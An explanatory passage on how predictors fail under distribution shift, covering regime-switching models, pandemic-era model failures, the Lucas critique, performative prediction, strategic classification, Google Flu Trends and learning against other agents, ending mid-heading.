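The economist James Hamilton published the standard model of regime changes in 1989, in an article on the business cycle. It assumes that the environment is always in one of a few regimes, for instance calm or crisis, and that each regime has its own distribution of outcomes. In the simplest form,

yₜ = μ(sₜ) + noise,

where sₜ is the regime in month t and μ(sₜ) is the average outcome in that regime. The regimes follow a Markov chain, which means that the chance of switching depends only on the current regime. With two regimes the chain needs two numbers: the chance p that a crisis month follows a calm one, and the chance q that a calm month follows a crisis one. The average crisis then lasts 1/q months, and in the long run crises take up a share p/(p + q) of all months.

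Suppose a lender's crises last 12 months on average and take up 5 per cent of months. Then the monthly chance that a crisis ends, q, is 8.3 per cent, and the chance that one starts in a calm month, p, is 0.44 per cent, so a calm spell lasts 19 years on average.

Nobody observes the regime directly, so the model infers it from the outcomes. Suppose that the lender has unusually high losses in 10 per cent of calm months and 60 per cent of crisis months. If last month was certainly calm, the chance of a crisis this month is 0.44 per cent before any losses come in. After a month of high losses, Bayes' rule raises it to

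0.0044 × 0.6 / (0.0044 × 0.6 + 0.9956 × 0.1) = 2.6 per cent.

The model then uses p and q to carry this probability forward to the next month and updates it again. Second, third and fourth months of high losses raise it to 15, 49 and 83 per cent. It takes the lender four months to become fairly sure of the crisis, a third of the way through an average one. Crises are so rare that a single month of high losses is much more likely to be bad luck than a crisis.

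### The error when crises become more common

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher, uses Hamilton's model to analyse a predictor's error. It treats the training data as a mixture in which a share π of cases comes from crises. A predictor's overall error is then

R = (1 − π) × R_calm + π × R_crisis.

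Suppose that the lender's predictor is wrong in 2 per cent of cases in calm months and 20 per cent in crisis months. If 5 per cent of months are crisis months, its error is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 per cent. If the share rises to 60 per cent, the error is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.8 per cent, although the predictor is exactly as good in each regime as before. In general,

R_new − R_old = (π_new − π_old) × (R_crisis − R_calm),

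which here is 0.55 × 18 = 9.9 points. The environment alone determines the first bracket. A better predictor can only reduce the second.

Ordinary training puts little weight on the second bracket because it minimises the error under the old mixture. Suppose a rival predictor has an error of 1 per cent in calm months and 25 per cent in crises. Its error on the old records is 2.2 per cent, so it beats the lender's predictor in any held-out test. When 60 per cent of months are crisis months, its error rises to 15.4 per cent and it does worse than the lender's predictor.

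The formula assumes that the next crisis resembles the crises in the records. Under that assumption, the regime is a missing feature, like the closed businesses in the lockdown example. If the next crisis is of a new type, the 20 per cent figure may be far too low. Poudel proves that if the records contain no crisis, some error remains in the worst case however many calm months they cover, because very different crises are compatible with the same calm data.

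Poudel also tested the idea on 25 years of daily prices for ten share indices, using a two-regime model to label the more volatile days as crisis days. Poudel trained five types of predictor on eight-year periods to forecast whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested each on the following two years. A penalty calculated from the crisis share in those two test years had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Poudel calculated the change in error from the same crisis shares. The more informative result is the correlation for a penalty calculated from the training years alone, which was 0.08 and indistinguishable from zero, so eight years of prices gave almost no indication of how much of the next two years would be a crisis.

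### Why one long crisis adds little information

Twelve crisis months in the records may sound like a reasonable sample, but if they all belong to one crisis they share its cause, its affected industries and the government's response to it. Suppose that the lender wants to know the average default rate in a crisis. Average rates differ between crises with a standard deviation of 6 points, and single months within a crisis vary around its average with a standard deviation of 3 points. With n months from k crises of equal length, the typical error of the lender's estimate is

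√(6²/k + 3²/n).

| Crisis months in the records | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.7 |
| 12 months from one crisis | 6.1 |
| 120 months from one crisis | 6.0 |
| 12 months from four crises | 3.1 |
| 12 months from twelve crises | 1.9 |

Eleven extra months of data from the same crisis barely improve the estimate, because they only average out the variation within that crisis. As with the survey of Northside households, collecting more data of the same kind gives a precise estimate of a different quantity from the one we want.

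Poudel derives a similar result from the switching probabilities. The method divides n months into blocks long enough to be nearly independent and counts the blocks as the effective sample. The block length is

ln(n / share of the rarer regime) / (p + q),

rounded up. For 20 years of the lender's monthly records, that gives blocks of 97 months, so only two fit. If each month's regime were independent of the last, with crises still taking up 5 per cent of months, the blocks would be 9 months long and 26 would fit. The method is very cautious, because 240 independent months should really count as 240, but it shows how much information long spells remove.

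### Predictors during the pandemic

Instacart, an American company whose shoppers collect groceries from local stores, uses a model to predict whether an item will be on the shelf. Starting in mid-March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, a measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 per cent, according to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020). Customers who had bought toilet paper only occasionally were stockpiling it, along with wipes, eggs and cheese. This was largely a concept shift, since the same item in the same store had become less likely to be there. According to a later Instacart post, broken supply chains and labour shortages also made stock levels fluctuate, and orders cancelled for lack of stock also rose, on a smaller scale, during floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula.

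By June the measure had recovered to only about 85 per cent, even though the engineers had retrained the model on very recent data. It is not entirely clear from Vanian's description what the measure counts. If it partly reflects the share of ordered items that shoppers find, it would fall in a shortage even if the predictions were right.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients who may be developing it. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the week about three weeks before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case with the week about three weeks after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per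 cent.

Part of this rise came from a fall in the number of patients, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled elective surgery. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would still have risen to 14 per cent. But alerts also rose, to 1,363 a day, and the inputs had clearly shifted towards sicker patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts became less accurate, and staff could have been overwhelmed even if every alert was correct.

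In a German study, *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) trained 269 models on 102,666 operations from 2014 to 2019 to predict which patients would die in hospital after surgery. They tested the models on data from January to March 2020 and then from April and May, during the first wave of COVID-19. The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the flagged patients die, fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

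The inputs changed. Obstetric cases, for example, rose from 19 to 25 per cent of patients. The death rate stayed at about 1 per cent, so this was not a label shift. The relation between inputs and deaths may also have changed, but the test can't show this reliably because only 22 patients died in April and May. With so few deaths, a standard formula gives the later AUROC a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the whole fall. Kagerbauer and colleagues report very small p-values, but these come from comparing 269 models on the same 22 deaths, so they overstate the certainty.

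As precautions during training, the team also tried giving older data less weight, using only the last six months of 2019, and rescaling the numerical inputs, but none of these prevented the decline. Favoring recent data could hardly have helped, since the second half of 2019 contained no more information about a pandemic than earlier years did.

The veterans' risk score got worse without losing its ability to rank patients. It flags the tenth of patients with the highest risk. Of those flagged at the end of 2016, 18.3 per cent were hospitalised or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3 per cent of those flagged at the end of 2020. Kolla and colleagues equate this drop to 18,288 additional false alarms. The score still caught about 48 per cent of all hospitalisations and deaths in both years.

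Most of the loss follows from the lower overall rate of hospitalisation and death. If the score had kept its 2016 rates of correct and false alarms, and only the overall rate had fallen to 3.0 per cent, 14.9 per cent of flagged patients would have been hospitalised or died. This accounts for more than three of the four points lost, so the effect was close to a pure label shift. Nineteen input variables, including telehealth use and hospital stays, also changed markedly. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the variables they had linked to the decline, its performance fell just as much. The largest single drop, from 18.4 to 15.7 per cent, coincided with the fall in the overall rate in early 2020.

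### How predictors age without a sudden shock

Predictors also lose accuracy when nothing dramatic happens. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark of six tasks in which a model learns from earlier years and is tested on later ones. It compared 13 methods, including ordinary training (ERM). Some of the others continue training period by period, some look for features that work equally well in all periods, and one averages the network's weights during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the task of predicting deaths in hospital, where it gives AUROC times 100.

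| Task | Ordinary training, same period | Ordinary training, later period | Best of the 13 methods, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of pupils in school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Topic of a news article, from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
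| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

Ordinary training lost 11.5 points on average, or about 15 per cent of its original score. The *Wild-Time* abstract gives an average drop of 20 per cent, which doesn't match these figures. Five methods each came first on at least one task, but none was consistently better than ordinary training. A method designed to find features with the same relation to the label in every period did especially badly on research papers, with 35.8 per cent accuracy. *Wild-Time* dates from 2022 and used text models that are small by current standards, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

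Models can age much faster during a crisis. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* describes models trained on samples up to October 2020 to predict which COVID-19 patients would die. They performed significantly worse on patients from November and December than estimated from a shuffled split of the records.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested whether some kinds of neural network lose accuracy more slowly over time than others. They trained each network on all data up to a certain year and tested it on every later period, repeating this for a series of end years. On the school portraits, convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate. They reached about 92.8 per cent within the training period but lost nearly 14 points on later years. The smallest of the simple networks with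 no built-in knowledge of images started at 69.3 per cent and lost 7.1 points. Pretrained networks with frozen weights, where training adjusted only the final weighted sum, lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a network most accurate in one period are also the first to lose their value. The saliency maps, which show the parts of a portrait that most affect the output, fit this explanation. But the convolutional networks were still far more accurate than the simple network on later years, at about 79 per cent against 62. They had also started further above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and they lost about a third of that advantage, while the simple network lost slightly more than a third of its own. The study includes no significance tests, and the networks differed in size as well as design.

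In the same study, most models that assigned research papers to seven subject categories got only slightly worse over time. Their AUROC (times 100) started at about 97 to 98 and fell by only 2.7 to 3.4 points on later years. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that RoBERTa, the pretrained language network behind all these models, had already learned the relevant vocabulary. This pretraining also makes the test easier than real use. RoBERTa appeared in 2019, so a model "trained up to 2010" relied on features learned partly from text written after 2010. Frozen image networks have a similar advantage on old portraits, because their pretraining included modern photographs.

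A language model can fail in two ways when someone asks about the time after its training text ends. The answer to a question may have changed while the wording stayed the same, as when a new person takes public office, which is a concept shift. The question may also be about people or events that appear nowhere in the training text, so support is missing. Lazaridou and colleagues, cited by Yao and colleagues, found that language models were worse at predicting text from after their training period, and did worse the later the text was written.

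### Predictors that held up, and the selection of cases

Some predictors keep working in a changed environment. A model at Amsterdam University Medical Centers predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) ran it in the background on 3,035 emergency visits from October 2021 to September 2022 (*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*). Nearly 11 per cent of the patients had COVID-19, which did not occur in the training data. Hospital rules and treatments were also changing from month to month. The model's average AUROC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier tests.

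The model uses vital signs and common laboratory values, and the typical values of most of these had hardly changed since training. That may explain its stability, although the study did not test this. Monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without triggering an alarm, so the monthly checks could easily have missed a modest decline lasting a month or two. The stable average over the whole year is better evidence of stability. The veterans' score was stable in ordinary times too, with no significant change on any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores.

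The published failures may be a biased sample. Researchers have more reason to write about a model that failed than about one that kept working, and several of these cases came to light because someone had already noticed a problem. For the *Wild-Time* benchmark, Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. Researchers can therefore use it to compare remedies, but not to estimate how often predictors become less accurate over time.

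The objection is right about frequency, but selection can also hide failures. An organisation that doesn't monitor its predictor won't discover that it has failed, and a company that does discover a failure may not publish it. Schinkel and colleagues searched the medical literature in May 2023 and found little research on whether deployed models lose accuracy. Most studies retrained a model and measured the improvement without first showing that its performance had declined.

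Studies that follow every site or patient in a system are less affected by selection. The sepsis study covered 24 hospitals, not only the one where nurses had complained. The share of patients with alerts generally rose in the larger hospitals, but results were mixed in the smaller ones.

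## People and programs that change their behaviour

Some shifts happen because people or programs respond to a policy, a forecast or one another, whereas the shoppers who emptied the shelves in March 2020 were not reacting to Instacart's model. Households may save less once the government promises them a larger pension. Drivers who hear that a road will be slow take a different one, so the forecast changes the traffic. Loan applicants who find out what raises their score adjust their applications, and malware authors alter their programs to get past detectors. Trading programs compete with other trading programs that keep learning from the same prices.

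A held-out test can't measure the effect of such responses, just as it can't measure the effect of changes from outside. But whoever introduces the policy or the predictor at least knows when it will start and can often guess why people would respond, an advantage nobody had with the pandemic.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas attacked the way governments used large statistical models of the economy. The equations of such a model came from historical data. One might predict household spending from income, another investment from interest rates. To compare policies, advisers entered a new tax rate or interest rate, kept all the fitted coefficients and calculated what would follow. Lucas's argument against this has three premises:

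1. The equations describe people's decisions, such as how much to spend, save or invest.
2. People base those decisions partly on what they expect, so they decide differently when the things they have to forecast start to behave differently.
3. A new policy changes how those things behave.

A new policy therefore changes the equations too, so coefficients estimated under the old policy can give misleading predictions of the new one's effects.

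Suppose that households spend 10 cents of every dollar from a one-off tax rebate, but 80 cents of every dollar from a tax cut they expect to last. If all past tax cuts were one-off rebates, a government that forecasts from those records will expect a permanent $100 billion cut to add $10 billion of spending, when it will add $80 billion. The records don't include what households expected, so expectations are a missing feature here, as closed businesses were for the lender. Following Lucas, economists tried to model the underlying causes of decisions, such as preferences and technology, in the hope that these would stay the same under a new policy.

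Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had made similar arguments decades earlier. The best-known application is to the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. If a central bank raises inflation permanently to exploit this tendency, firms come to expect the higher inflation and the gain in employment disappears.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how much the equations will change. Households may not notice a new policy, or may follow rules of thumb that hardly depend on it. Policies also vary all the time, and people may treat a modest change as part of the usual variation. Econometricians have therefore tested whether the fitted equations changed in periods when policy clearly did. Carlo Favero and David Hendry reviewed such tests in *Testing the Lucas Critique* (1992). In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson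 and John Irons searched the literature that cited Lucas and found almost no evidence that the critique mattered empirically. Several estimated relations, including some for the demand for money, had stayed stable through changes of policy.

Jesper Lindé objected in 2001 that the usual tests are too weak. He simulated economies in which the critique held by construction, and the tests often failed to detect it in samples of realistic length. The stable equations are therefore weak evidence that people ignore policy, but better evidence that an old relation can remain accurate enough for forecasting when policy changes moderately.

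### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes the applicant more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Write P_f(X, Y) for the joint distribution that results when people use the predictor f. The performative risk of f is then

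PR(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P_f.

In ordinary training, the predictor f affects only the loss, but when people change their behaviour in response to f, it also affects the data distribution. Old records then can't be used to compare f with another predictor unless we know how people would respond to each.

Perdomo and colleagues define two goals. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable predictor has the lowest average loss on the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data would return the same predictor. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that such data can't refute the stable predictor's optimality.

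Suppose a city broadcasts a forecast of the delay on its ring road, and the actual delay in minutes is

delay = 30 − 0.5 × forecast,

because more drivers avoid the road when the forecast is higher. Before the broadcasts began, the delay was 30 minutes, so a predictor trained on the old records forecasts 30. But once drivers hear it, the delay is 15 minutes. The city retrains on the new data and forecasts 15, which brings more drivers back and produces a delay of 22.5 minutes. The next forecasts are 22.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20, where forecast and delay agree. The distance from 20 halves in each round and changes sign.

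The table compares this with stronger responses. Each example starts with a forecast of 30 minutes and has a stable forecast of 20 minutes.

| Drivers' response | Retraining data | Successive forecasts (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay = 30 − 0.5 × forecast | Latest round | 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75, 20.6, 19.7 |
| Delay = 40 − forecast | Latest round | 30, 10, 30, 10, 30, 10 |
| Delay = 44 − 1.2 × forecast | Latest round | 30, 8, 34.4, 2.7, 40.7, 0 |
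| Delay = 44 − 1.2 × forecast | All rounds so far | 30, 8, 21.2, 20.3, 20.1, 20.1 |

If drivers respond one for one, the forecasts alternate forever. If they respond more strongly, the forecasts move further from 20 each round until the delay reaches zero, then jump between 0 and 44. Averaging the delays over all rounds solves the problem in this example, because the high and low ones cancel out. This contradicts the usual advice to rely on recent data after a change, but that advice suits outside changes better than changes that the retraining itself keeps causing.

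Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of the result. They measure the strength of the response by a number ε, the distance by which the distribution moves for each unit of change in the predictor's parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

ε < γ/β,

where γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For the squared loss in the traffic example γ equals β, so the condition is that drivers respond less than one for one. Without any one of the theorem's assumptions, retraining can fail to converge.

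A neural network does not usually meet these conditions, since its loss is not convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of the network's predictions instead of its weights. This makes sense because drivers respond to the forecast they hear, and networks with different weights can give the same forecast.

Some situations have no stable predictor. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. A restaurant would be in this position if everyone stayed away when the forecast was "full" and came when it was "empty". Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, and the forecaster's best option is to predict ½, which always gives an error of ½.

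Even when a stable predictor exists, it need not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because it makes the true chance exactly 75 per cent, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3 per cent overstates the true chance, which rises only to 76.7 per cent, but its average squared error is 0.1833, the lowest possible, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

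Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, stable and optimal predictors lie close together when the response is weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that the two can also be far apart and give conditions for minimising the performative risk directly. Neither stability nor optimality guarantees a good result for the people concerned. For example, a bank may forecast defaults very accurately while its high interest rates drive customers into default.

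### Gaming a classifier

Students do better at school when their parents own more books. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) ask what would happen if a school used the number of books in admissions. Parents could buy books that nobody reads to improve their children's chances. The economist Charles Goodhart had observed the same problem in monetary policy, and people now summarise his law by saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

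Hardt and colleagues describe the situation as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. "Contestant" sees the classifier and may change the input from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), choosing

x′ to maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Contestant gains 2 from being accepted instead of rejected, so it changes a rejected input only if the cost is below 2. Jury wants its verdict on the changed input to match the correct verdict on the original. Since Jury moves first, the best classifier is the one that works best after Contestant has responded.

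Suppose the right rule is to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, a place is worth $1,000 to a family, and a second-hand book costs $20. A family will buy up to 49 books to get a place. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, every family with 51 or more books gets in. If it publishes a threshold of 149, a family with 100 books buys 49 more and a family with 99 doesn't buy the 50 it would need, so the school admits exactly the families it wanted.

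The stricter threshold restores the school's accuracy, but an honest family with 100 books now has to spend $980 to get what it already deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines a classifier's social burden as the average of such costs over everyone who truly qualifies. The calculation also assumes that all families pay the same price for books. If some can get them for $5, the school can't distinguish a family with many books from one that can buy them cheaply.

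Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms for cost functions of a simple form, in which each input has a price that doesn't depend on where Contestant starts. For general cost functions, they proved that finding even an approximately optimal classifier is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

Their game counts every change of input as gaming because it measures accuracy against the original input. Real people can also change the outcome. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have savings and default at a rate of 2 per cent, while the other half have none and default at a rate of 10 per cent. The lender announces that it favours savers. If half of those without savings borrow money for a day to show a balance, the default rate among apparent savers rises to

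(50 × 2 + 25 × 10) / 75 = 4.7 per cent,

and the overall rate stays at 6 per cent. The lender faces a concept shift. If the same applicants really save, and this makes them as reliable as other savers, the rate among savers remains 2 per cent and the overall rate falls to 4 per cent. Now only the mix of applicants has changed.

An honest change in behaviour makes a borrower less likely to default only if that behaviour affects repayment. If savings are merely a sign of a steady job, people who save without having such a job won't default less often. It is safer for the lender to reward a feature that causes repayment than one that only accompanies it, but the lender may not be able to tell them apart from the records alone.

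### Experiments with gaming

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They used 15 features and guessed how much a spammer would lose by changing each one. For instance, removing a link defeats the purpose of a spam message, while a spammer loses almost nothing by adding words. With even a small amount of simulated gaming, their classifier was more accurate than a standard one (a linear support vector machine), even when their guesses about these losses were fairly wrong.

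Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, train a predictor by minimising its loss on inputs that people have already changed in response to it. Ordinary training relies on smooth changes, but a slight change in the classifier can suddenly make it worthwhile for someone to alter an input, so Levanon and Rosenfeld use a smooth approximation of people's responses. They report that the method was effective in experiments on real and synthetic data. It depends on a model of how difficult or expensive changes are for people, but when this is uncertain, the method can train for the worst case within a plausible range.

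In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) simulated an organisation that instead retrains its predictor after each round of gaming. They chose an example in which the most informative behaviour is also the easiest to manipulate. The table gives the average squared error.

| Decision rule | If nobody responds | After people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the original data | 0.27 | 3,961 |
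| After 1 retraining | 3.3 | 626 |
| After 2 retrainings | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| After 100 retrainings | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| After 1,000 retrainings | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Rule that anticipates the response | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| The same, with costs badly misestimated | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Each retraining used the data from all earlier rounds. When Björkegren and colleagues used only the latest round, the rules kept alternating between a high and a low weight on the easy behaviour, as the traffic forecasts did when the response was strong. On the original data, the rule that anticipates gaming has more than 30 times the error of least squares, so it would fail a held-out test.

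The same team ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Companies there offer loans through apps that calculate a credit score from how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned to manipulate the scores. The researchers couldn't legally lend money, so their app paid people for behaving like a certain type of person. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that the user had a high income.

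They first measured how easily people change each behaviour by paying them to do so. Each cent of reward per text message led to about 24.5 more texts a week, while each cent per person called in working hours led to only 0.5 more people called. Simple quantities such as average call length were easier to manipulate than complex ones such as the variation in call length. They also estimated that the person at the 90th percentile found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as the person at the 10th.

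When the researchers disclosed the rules, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 8 per cent for models that allowed for gaming. The experiment is stronger evidence than the simulations because people were responding to actual payments. Its main weakness is that the models predicted poorly on some tasks even before any gaming. For example, 12 phone features explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income. The rewards were also small and lasted for weeks, whereas borrowers who need a loan have more at stake and more time to learn.

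Gaming can improve predictions when the people who find a feature easiest to manipulate are also the ones the organisation is looking for, because manipulation then adds information. Björkegren and colleagues give a simulated example in which manipulation improves the predictions of ordinary least squares.

### Separating traders' responses from overfitting

A predictor may do worse after publication because people respond to it, or because it was never as good as it seemed. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separate these explanations for 97 variables that, according to 80 academic studies, predict which shares will do well. For each variable, they form a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares with the best forecasts and bets against the fifth with the worst. They compare the portfolio's returns during the period the original study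 covered, between the end of that period and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

Before publication, few traders know about the variable, so any fall in returns should come mainly from overfitting, which occurs because researchers try many variables and publish the ones that happened to work. After publication, traders can buy the same shares, which raises their price and removes the profit. Overfitting contributes to the gap between the training error and the error in the old environment, while the traders' response changes the environment.

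The average monthly return was 0.58 per cent in the original period, 0.40 per cent between that period and publication, and 0.26 per cent after publication. In a regression that compares each variable only with itself, returns were 26 per cent lower than in the original period before publication and 58 per cent lower after it. McLean and Pontiff attribute the 32-point difference to traders who learned from the publication. They consider it a lower bound because some traders had read the drafts and reduced the returns before publication.

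Other results fit this explanation. Returns fell less for portfolios of shares that are costly or risky to trade, where competition should be weaker. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and so did bets against those forecast to do poorly. The decline in returns remained after the researchers allowed for a general trend over time.

The exact split is less certain than these figures suggest. In a draft with 82 variables, McLean and Pontiff (2013) estimated declines of only about 10 and 35 per cent, and they couldn't distinguish the first from zero. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, from the asset manager CFM, finds that the year of publication alone explains 30 per cent of the differences in how much published strategies decline, which would fit either explanation. Its other important variables point to overfitting. The comparison itself is also a problem,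 because variables that researchers found by mechanical data mining kept about 51 per cent of their returns after the original period, almost the same as the 53 per cent for published ones. If unpublished variables decline as much, publication can't be the main cause, although traders may find such variables by data mining too.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used people's searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two longer. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues, who described the method in *Nature* in 2009, compared 50 million common search queries with past CDC figures and used a program to select the 45 that together matched them best. On held-out weeks from 2007 and 2008, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official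 figures.

In spring 2009 Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised it. David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the revised system's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13 the estimates reached about twice the official figure.

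Google's engineers said the estimates were too high because heavy news coverage of flu that winter had led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues replied that the estimates had also been too high in the previous season, and suggested two other causes. One was overfitting. Google had chosen from 50 million candidate queries by how well they matched only 1,152 data points, and some would match merely because they were popular in winter. The other was that Google kept changing its search engine. When it began to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, users probably made more flu searches for the same amount of flu.

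Nobody has settled how much each cause contributed. Google never published the 45 queries, so outsiders couldn't check whether the errors began when the search engine changed or when news coverage increased. The searches still contained information. A simple forecast from two-week-old CDC figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's estimates, but combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

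### Learning against other learners

A football player who takes penalties scores 90 per cent of the time if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and 50 per cent if the keeper guesses right. Against a keeper who dives left 30 per cent of the time, shots to the left succeed at a rate of

0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 90 = 78 per cent,

and shots to the right at only 62 per cent. The player learns to shoot left. The keeper learns from the same shots and starts to dive left 80 per cent of the time, and the success rate on the left drops to 58 per cent. The rules of football, the player's skill and the keeper's reach are all the same as before.

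In general, if the outcome depends on what another agent does, then

P(outcome | my action) = Σ P(other's action) × P(outcome | my action, other's action),

with the sum over the other's possible actions. The second factor is fixed by the rules of the game, but the first changes whenever the other agent learns. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Each learner faces a concept shift that its opponents cause, and its own learning causes one for them. Retraining can't be relied on to end the process, because the opponents retrain too.

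Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves get data from only one narrow kind of partner. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues studied this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Programs that had trained together scored about 24 of 25 points. Programs from separate runs of the same training method averaged below 3 when paired, because each run had produced its own private meanings for the hints. A training method that discourages arbitrary conventions raised the score with unfamiliar partners to about 15 and barely changed the score with familiar ones.

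Unfamiliar opponents cause similar failures in competitive games. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained other programs specifically to beat it. These programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs can beat them. KataGo's strength against itself depended on positions that good players tend to reach. Later researchers trained versions of KataGo against such opponents, but newly trained opponents still beat those versions in most games.

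### Trading programs that change prices

Financial markets combine several of these effects because traders' forecasts move the prices everyone learns from. The preprint *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market to study what happens when forecasting programs improve. In the model, every investor sees the same public record of prices, payouts and economic figures. Each also has a private clue, such as news from a supplier that orders are strong. A better program extracts more from the public record but has no additional data.

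The size of an investor's trade in response to a private clue is

β / (γ × v),

where β is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast, v is the remaining uncertainty and γ is the investor's caution. An upgrade affects this in two ways. A program that has already inferred strong sales from public reports learns less from the supplier, so β falls. The better forecast also reduces v, which encourages larger trades. If β falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and v from 1 to 0.9, with γ equal to 1, the response falls from 0.4 to 0.33. Shimao proves that under certain conditions the first effect is always the larger one when investors first adopt the better program.

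Investors can then learn less from prices about what others have discovered privately. In a numerical example, the precision of prices as a signal of new private information falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when the better programs start trading, and to 2.07 after investors retrain on the new prices. In one example, much of the additional loss comes from investors who never upgraded but retrained their old programs on prices that other people's upgrades had changed.

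The same prices become more useful to anyone who can't analyse the public record thoroughly, because they now partly reflect the better programs' conclusions. Shimao also simulated markets in which neural networks learn and trade. As more investors adopted the stronger networks, the benefit of seeing the current price rose by 12.4 per cent for an observer with a weak forecasting program and fell by 6.8 per cent for one with a strong program. The advantage of upgrading fell by 44 per cent. Some of the networks' coefficients kept drifting even after repeated retraining on fresh data.

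These results come from three training runs of a simulated market, and evidence from outside the simulation is more limited. On 58,807 quarterly earnings reports from American companies, adding current market data reduced a simple model's squared forecast error by 0.60 per cent and a richer model's by 0.14 per cent. Shimao also gave two OpenAI language models the same hypothetical private estimate in 50 cases. The newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6 per cent less than the older GPT-5.2. Both findings fit the idea that better forecasters depend less on additional information. But neither involved programs whose trades changed real prices, so the effect of AI trading on actual markets remains untested.

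## The argument for learned features, and whether they contain the needed information

A lender that recorded which businesses were open could have kept its forecasts accurate during the lockdown, but it would have had to choose that feature before anyone knew a lockdown was coming. Supporters of automatic feature extraction hope to avoid this problem by using deep networks, which compute hundreds or thousands of features from raw data. Some of these features may contain the information that turns out to matter, even if no analyst would have thought of it.

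### The claim

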